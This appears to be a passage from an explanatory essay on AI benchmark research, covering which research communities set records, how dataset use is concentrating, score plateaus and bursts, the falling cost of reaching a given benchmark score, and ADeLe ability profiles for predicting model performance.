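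The data include only published attempts. A company may train dozens of versions of a system and publish only the best, which appears as a single result. A small university group may publish every version it trains. The group would then look more persevering and the company more efficient, even if the company had made more attempts.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn that their results cannot be extrapolated beyond the popular machine-learning benchmarks they selected, although they think others could extend the method to other areas of AI or to robotics. The warning is particularly relevant to their results on hybrid communities. Large companies probably compete hardest on popular benchmarks, because they have the most to gain from a record on a widely watched test. A university group may have no companies to compete with on an obscure benchmark with six results.

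### Who supplies the tests

The 2021 study of 25 benchmarks concerns the people who compete on them. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, examined where datasets come from and how researchers use them, covering 2015 to 2020. They also relied on Papers With Code. They explain in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that they took about 4,000 of the most widely cited datasets and about 40,000 papers that cited them, and divided the papers into 137 research communities. They use "community" differently, to mean a group of papers on the same task, whether or not their authors have worked together.

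For each task, Koch and colleagues measured how evenly papers used the available datasets. They used the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if papers use every dataset equally often and approaches 1 if nearly all papers use the same one. For example, if 85 of 100 papers use one dataset and five use each of three others, the index is 0.6.

Koch and colleagues found that research was concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), they also found that many of these datasets were made for other purposes, and that a few powerful institutions provided them.

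Concentration has some advantages. Researchers need to use the same test to compare their systems directly, and they learn more about which method is better from 80 results on one benchmark than from one result on each of 80 benchmarks. However, *The Benchmarking Epistemology* also cites an argument that a single dominant benchmark favours methods that already suit its idiosyncrasies. But when there are several benchmarks, researchers may pick the ones on which their own systems do best.

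Together, the two 2021 studies raise the possibility that the same institutions supply the tests and set the records. An institution that makes a dataset knows it better than its competitors do and can start work on it earlier. It will also tend to choose problems it already cares about. But the studies measured different things, and a powerful institution that supplies a dataset need not be the one that holds the record on it. To test this possibility, someone would have to match the makers of each dataset with the communities behind its SOTA jumps, then compare the makers' success on their own datasets with their success on other people's.

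### Repeating the study now

Both studies relied on Papers With Code, a website that Meta ran until closing it in July 2025. An archive of its data survives, and volunteers have used it to build new sites. Papers With Code 2's *Browse State-of-the-Art* lists 40,176 benchmarks across 2,101 tasks and invites people to submit new results. CodeSOTA is much smaller, with more than 1,500 results across more than 140 datasets. That is around 11 results per dataset, compared with about 80 per benchmark in the 2021 study, so there are few jumps to analyse.

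The archive has enough data to repeat the original analysis with a correction for the number of attempts, or to extend it to many more benchmarks. Updating the analysis is harder, because someone has to collect the results published since the closure. Volunteers will probably cover famous benchmarks better than obscure ones, so a gap in the data could look like a fall in activity.

Authorship has also changed in ways that make communities harder to identify. OpenAI put only its own name at the head of its 2023 GPT-4 report, while Google's first Gemini report had more than 1,000 authors. A paper with n authors creates n(n − 1)/2 links between them, which is 10 links for five authors and 499,500 for 1,000. A single report could therefore outweigh thousands of ordinary papers in the network. An analyst can reduce this problem by giving each link less weight when a paper has more authors. That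 doesn't help when a report names only a company, so the analyst would have to treat the company itself as the unit.

Researchers also have to choose which benchmarks to use. In *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025), Cebrian and colleagues compared the spread of language models with the spread of the benchmarks used to test them. They found that influence over evaluation was becoming more centralised, even though more countries and organisations now build models, and benchmarks come from open-source collectives, companies and student workshops.

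A few benchmarks can dominate even when most have a single user. This result is therefore compatible with that of Baack and colleagues (2026), who found that 63.2% of the benchmarks model builders highlight were used by only one builder each. If builders highlighted 100 benchmarks, 63 with one user each and 37 with eight each, the single-user benchmarks would account for only 63 of the 359 uses, or 18%.

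A benchmark can't be used to find out which communities set records if only one company reports scores on it, because every record then belongs to that company and each of its new models only has to beat the previous one. Repeating the 2021 study would therefore require using the minority of benchmarks that several builders share, or having an independent evaluator run all the models on the same tests. An independent evaluator would also include models whose builders had chosen not to publish a poor score.

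## What the two studies offer to forecasting

Neither study makes or scores a dated forecast, such as a 70% chance that some system will exceed 90% on a named benchmark, for under a dollar per task, by the end of 2027. Forecasters often grade such forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and this forecast would score 0.09 if the system arrived in time and 0.49 if it didn't.

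Martínez-Plumed and colleagues make modest claims about forecasting. In 2018, they wrote that comparing systems on a Pareto frontier "suggests a more principled approach to forecasting future developments in AI". In *Between Progress and Potential Impact of AI*, they changed this to forecasting the impact of those developments. The new wording suits the method better, because a system's cost affects who will use it but does not determine what researchers will discover next. The abstract of the 2021 study does not mention forecasting, so a forecaster has to infer the study's usefulness from its results.

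### Automation at what cost?

The 2018 paper's most practical point for forecasters is that the probability of automating a given task might change completely depending on what "automation" means. A forecaster may mean automation at a reasonable price, automation with a little human help, or full automation whatever it costs. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues cite Frey and Osborne's well-known study of which jobs computers could take over as one of the works where it is hard to tell which meaning applies.

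Suppose an insurance clerk costs $20 per claim. System P costs $1 per claim and passes 5% of claims to the clerk, so it removes 95% of the clerk's work and the average cost is $1 + 0.05 × $20 = $2. System Q automates the work fully but costs $50 per claim, so an insurer would lose money by using it. A forecast that "AI will automate insurance claims by 2028" could come true because Q exists, even if no insurer uses it. The forecast could also fail because only P exists, even if most of the clerks have already gone.

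The amount of human help can also matter more than the price of computing. Halving P's computing cost would save the insurer 50 cents per claim, but if P passed 10% of claims to people instead of 5%, the insurer would pay an extra dollar per claim.

### Extending the research gradient

A forecaster could also try to extrapolate the research gradient, the direction in which performance and costs change from one system to the next. The authors describe past gradients but do not say that anyone can extend them. Doing so is risky because, in both ImageNet and Atari, they saw researchers turn towards efficiency only later. Someone who extended the early ImageNet trend would have missed the small networks for phones.

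Knowing what receivers want may help to predict such turns. Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that researchers can sometimes learn receivers' preferences in advance and explore the configurations they need. For example, the spread of smartphones created demand for networks that run on little power. These preferences are evidence about the direction of research, but not its speed.

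The frontier is more useful for predicting adoption. In the earlier example, systems A and B have scores of 60 and 80 at costs of 100 and 300. A receiver who values each point at 5 gets 5 × 60 − 100 = 200 from A and 5 × 80 − 300 = 100 from B, so the receiver chooses A. If B's cost fell to 150, the receiver would get 250 from B and switch, although no one had set a new record. An analyst who knew what this receiver would pay per point could calculate the switching point beforehand.

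### Communities and the next record

The 2021 study bears on the narrower question of who is likely to set the next record and how soon. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found that hybrid communities are more likely to set records, which suggests that a forecaster can treat their presence as a sign of records to come. The forecaster can do this without knowing why these communities do better, as long as companies keep choosing their university partners in the same way.

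The forecaster also needs to know how many attempts to expect. If each attempt by a hybrid community has a 6% chance of setting a record and each attempt by others has a 3% chance, ten hybrid attempts are about as likely as twenty attempts by others to produce at least one record (about 46%).

Timing is another difficulty. If an analyst groups researchers into communities using papers from the whole period, some of the collaborations will have begun after the records were set. A university team that set a record alone and later attracted a company as a partner would count as hybrid, and being hybrid would seem to predict a record that was set before the partnership began. A fair test would group researchers using only papers published before a cut-off date, then check which communities set records afterwards.

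Even a successful test would give forecasters little information about the size of the next record. The model of record sizes in Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* implies that about one improvement in fifty is more than ten times as large as recent ones. If improvements are independent, there is an 18% chance of at least one such jump in the next ten records, and the chance reaches 50% after about 35 records. Forecasters should therefore assign some probability to a very large jump, even on a benchmark where recent gains have been small.

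### Plateaus and bursts

Later evidence weakens the case for extrapolating score curves. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues gathered results for 1,688 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. They found that many benchmarks quickly approached saturation, where scores have little room left to rise, and that gains on various tasks came in unforeseen bursts. They reached the same conclusions in a fuller version of the paper, which covers 3,765 benchmarks.

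In the fuller version, Ott and colleagues took 1,079 score curves with at least five entries over at least a year and sorted them by shape. Only 460 of them (43%) rose fairly steadily, the pattern that suits extrapolation best. Another 378 rose early and then levelled off, and 241 stayed nearly flat before a sharp rise. Many benchmarks have too little data even for this exercise, since only about half had results from three or more dates.

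A flat curve is particularly hard to interpret. The technology may have stalled, researchers may have lost interest, or the best systems may have reached the benchmark's ceiling, which can be below 100% if some of the test set's answers are wrong. These explanations lead to different forecasts. New interest could restart progress on a neglected benchmark, but more effort won't produce real progress on one that has reached its ceiling.

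Hindsight also affects what counts as a burst. Ott and colleagues measure each gain as a share of the total improvement between the first and last records:

rᵢ = (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) / (M − A)

Rᵢ is the new record, Rᵢ₋₁ the previous one, A the first result and M the last. If the records are 60, 65, 67 and 80, the final gain of 13 points is 65% of the total gain. If someone later reaches 100, the same 13 points become 32.5%. This is a reasonable way to describe past progress, but a forecaster doesn't know M.

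Missing results can create bursts too. If the true records were 70, 73, 76 and 79 and a database lacked the middle two, a steady climb would look like a single nine-point jump. From a sample of 365 papers, Ott and colleagues estimated that Papers With Code had captured about a third of the papers that set records. The estimate is rough because the sample contained only 14 papers with records missing from the site, and the usual 95% interval for that count puts coverage between about 20% and 60%. The 2021 study of communities used the same site, so it may have credited some groups with records that others had already beaten.

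### The falling price of a score

Costs have followed a more regular trend than scores. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) measured how the cost of reaching a given score has changed since 2023 on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. On average it fell by about 47% a quarter, which leaves about 8% (0.53⁴) of the original cost after a year, roughly a 13-fold fall. This is close to an extrapolated research gradient, with performance held fixed while the cost changes.

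At that rate, a task that costs $100 today would cost $7.69 after one year and $0.59 after two. But Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the cost of achieving a given score falls 75-fold a year when the score is first reached, and only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The table applies these rates to the same $100 task. The second row assumes that the rate slows smoothly over the two years, and the third assumes that it slows no further.

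| Performance level | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate, 13-fold a year | $7.69 | $0.59 |
| Newly reached | $2.67 | $0.28 |
| Reached two years ago | $21.28 | $4.53 |

A forecaster who applied the average rate of decline to every task would overestimate the future cost of new abilities and underestimate the cost of older ones. In an extreme case, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, fell from 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 to 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna in just under 18 months, according to Roodman and Bye. That is a drop of more than 80-fold a year, about six times the average rate.

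Estimates of how fast prices fall also depend on the benchmark and the method. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites another group's estimates of 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems, MATH 500, and only 3.23-fold on another, AIME 2024. At those rates, a $100 task would cost about $4 or $31 after a year. The paper also cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate that token prices at a fixed level of performance were falling 10- to 1,000-fold a year.

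Price is also an imperfect proxy for the resources a system uses. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level of performance can briefly charge a premium before competition brings the price down. Suppose a seller spends $4 on computing for a task and charges $10. A year later, facing a new rival, it spends $3.50 and charges $5. The price has halved, but resource use has fallen by only an eighth. A company backed by investors might even charge less than its costs, then raise the price when the money runs out.

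The price of a score also excludes other costs of completing a piece of work, such as human help, which may be most of the total. If the AI's part of a task costs $1 and a person spends $10 worth of time checking the result, the total is $11. If the price of AI then falls 13-fold, the total drops to about $10.08, or 8% less. To forecast the effect on employment or on a firm's costs, an analyst would need a separate trend for the amount of checking.

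A cheap model may also reach a score partly because its developers trained it on similar questions. In that case, the price of the score has fallen faster than the price of the ability the benchmark was meant to measure.

### When a capability becomes cheap

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also see the frontier as a warning system. They write that malicious actors may be able to obtain a powerful capability if it needs very few resources. The first system with a dangerous ability may be too expensive or too closely guarded for most people to misuse. A later system that only matches it sets no record, but if it costs a hundredth as much, many more people may be able to use that ability.

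Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures of performance. Anyone can download such a model and run it at home, and its developer can't then cut off a particular user, as a company selling access over the internet can. The lag therefore gives governments and companies a rough idea of how long they have to prepare after a new ability appears.

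It is only a rough guide, because general test scores may not track the abilities that matter for misuse, and computing may not be the scarce resource. If a harmful project requires rare materials or an expert's supervision, a cheaper model removes only part of the obstacle. An analyst can use the list of resources in the 2018 paper to ask which one currently stops someone and whether it is becoming cheaper. Cheaper computing is most worrying when the model also needs less expert help.

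### From tasks to abilities

Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and Gómez (2020) later considered what a result on one task implies about other tasks. In *AI Watch*, they proposed a database of AI results for the European Commission. They observed that after someone solves a task, researchers find it hard to tell whether the success will carry over if the data, the noise, the computing power or even the research team changes. They therefore wanted to combine results from related tasks into measures of ability.

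Two papers from 2021 extended the work on the resources AI needs and on its practical use. In *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference*, Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo studied the compute and energy used to run models rather than train them. They found that, for a steady rise in performance, energy use per task grew much more slowly than earlier accounts had suggested, partly because hardware became more efficient. They warned that total consumption could still climb as more people used AI. For example, if the energy per use halves while the number of uses grows tenfold, the total is five times as high.

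The other paper, *Futures of artificial intelligence through technology readiness levels*, uses a nine-level scale that runs from basic principles to proven use in the real world. Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo plotted readiness against generality, since a technology can be mature in a narrow form and experimental in a broad one. When the paper appeared, shops already sold robots that vacuumed floors, but a robot able to clean and tidy any home was far from a product. The chart shows how far each version is from proven use but doesn't give a date for its arrival.

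The most direct work on prediction is *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) by Zhou and colleagues, who include Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo. They built ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", from 16,108 questions in 20 benchmarks. A language model rated each question's demands on 18 scales, which cover skills such as spatial reasoning and several fields of knowledge. The researchers compared a sample of the ratings with human judgements. The levels run from 0 to 5 and above, and on most knowledge scales level 3 corresponds to high school and level 5 to graduate study or beyond.

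The model being tested then answers the questions. Its ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time on questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher. The chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve as the demand rises. With one plausible steepness, a model of ability 4 would succeed on 82% of questions at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 18% at level 5. The model's abilities on all the scales form its profile.

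A profile helps to explain failures that an average would hide. Suppose a model has ability 4 in mathematics and 3 in chemistry, and a question demands 2 in mathematics and 5 in chemistry. The average ability and the average demand are both 3.5, but the model will probably fail because of the chemistry. To predict results on unseen questions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program on each model's past successes and failures, with the demand ratings as input. These programs did at least as well as other methods, and their advantage was clearest on unfamiliar kinds of task.

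Microsoft Research's summary of the work gives an accuracy of about 88% for predicting whether GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B will answer correctly. Someone who always predicts success is right as often as the model is. An accuracy of 88% is therefore a large improvement on that strategy if the model answers half the questions correctly, but a much smaller one if it answers 80% correctly.

ADeLe can predict how an existing model will do on a new task, but it can't profile a future model because it needs the model's answers first. An analyst could plot the abilities of past models against their release dates and extend the line, but that would be extrapolating again. The first version of ADeLe also has no questions rated above level 5, so its estimates for the strongest models are less reliable. Any error in the forecast profile carries over to the predictions. If the analyst expects an ability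 of 5 and the new model has 4, its success rate on level 4 questions will be 50% instead of the predicted 82%.
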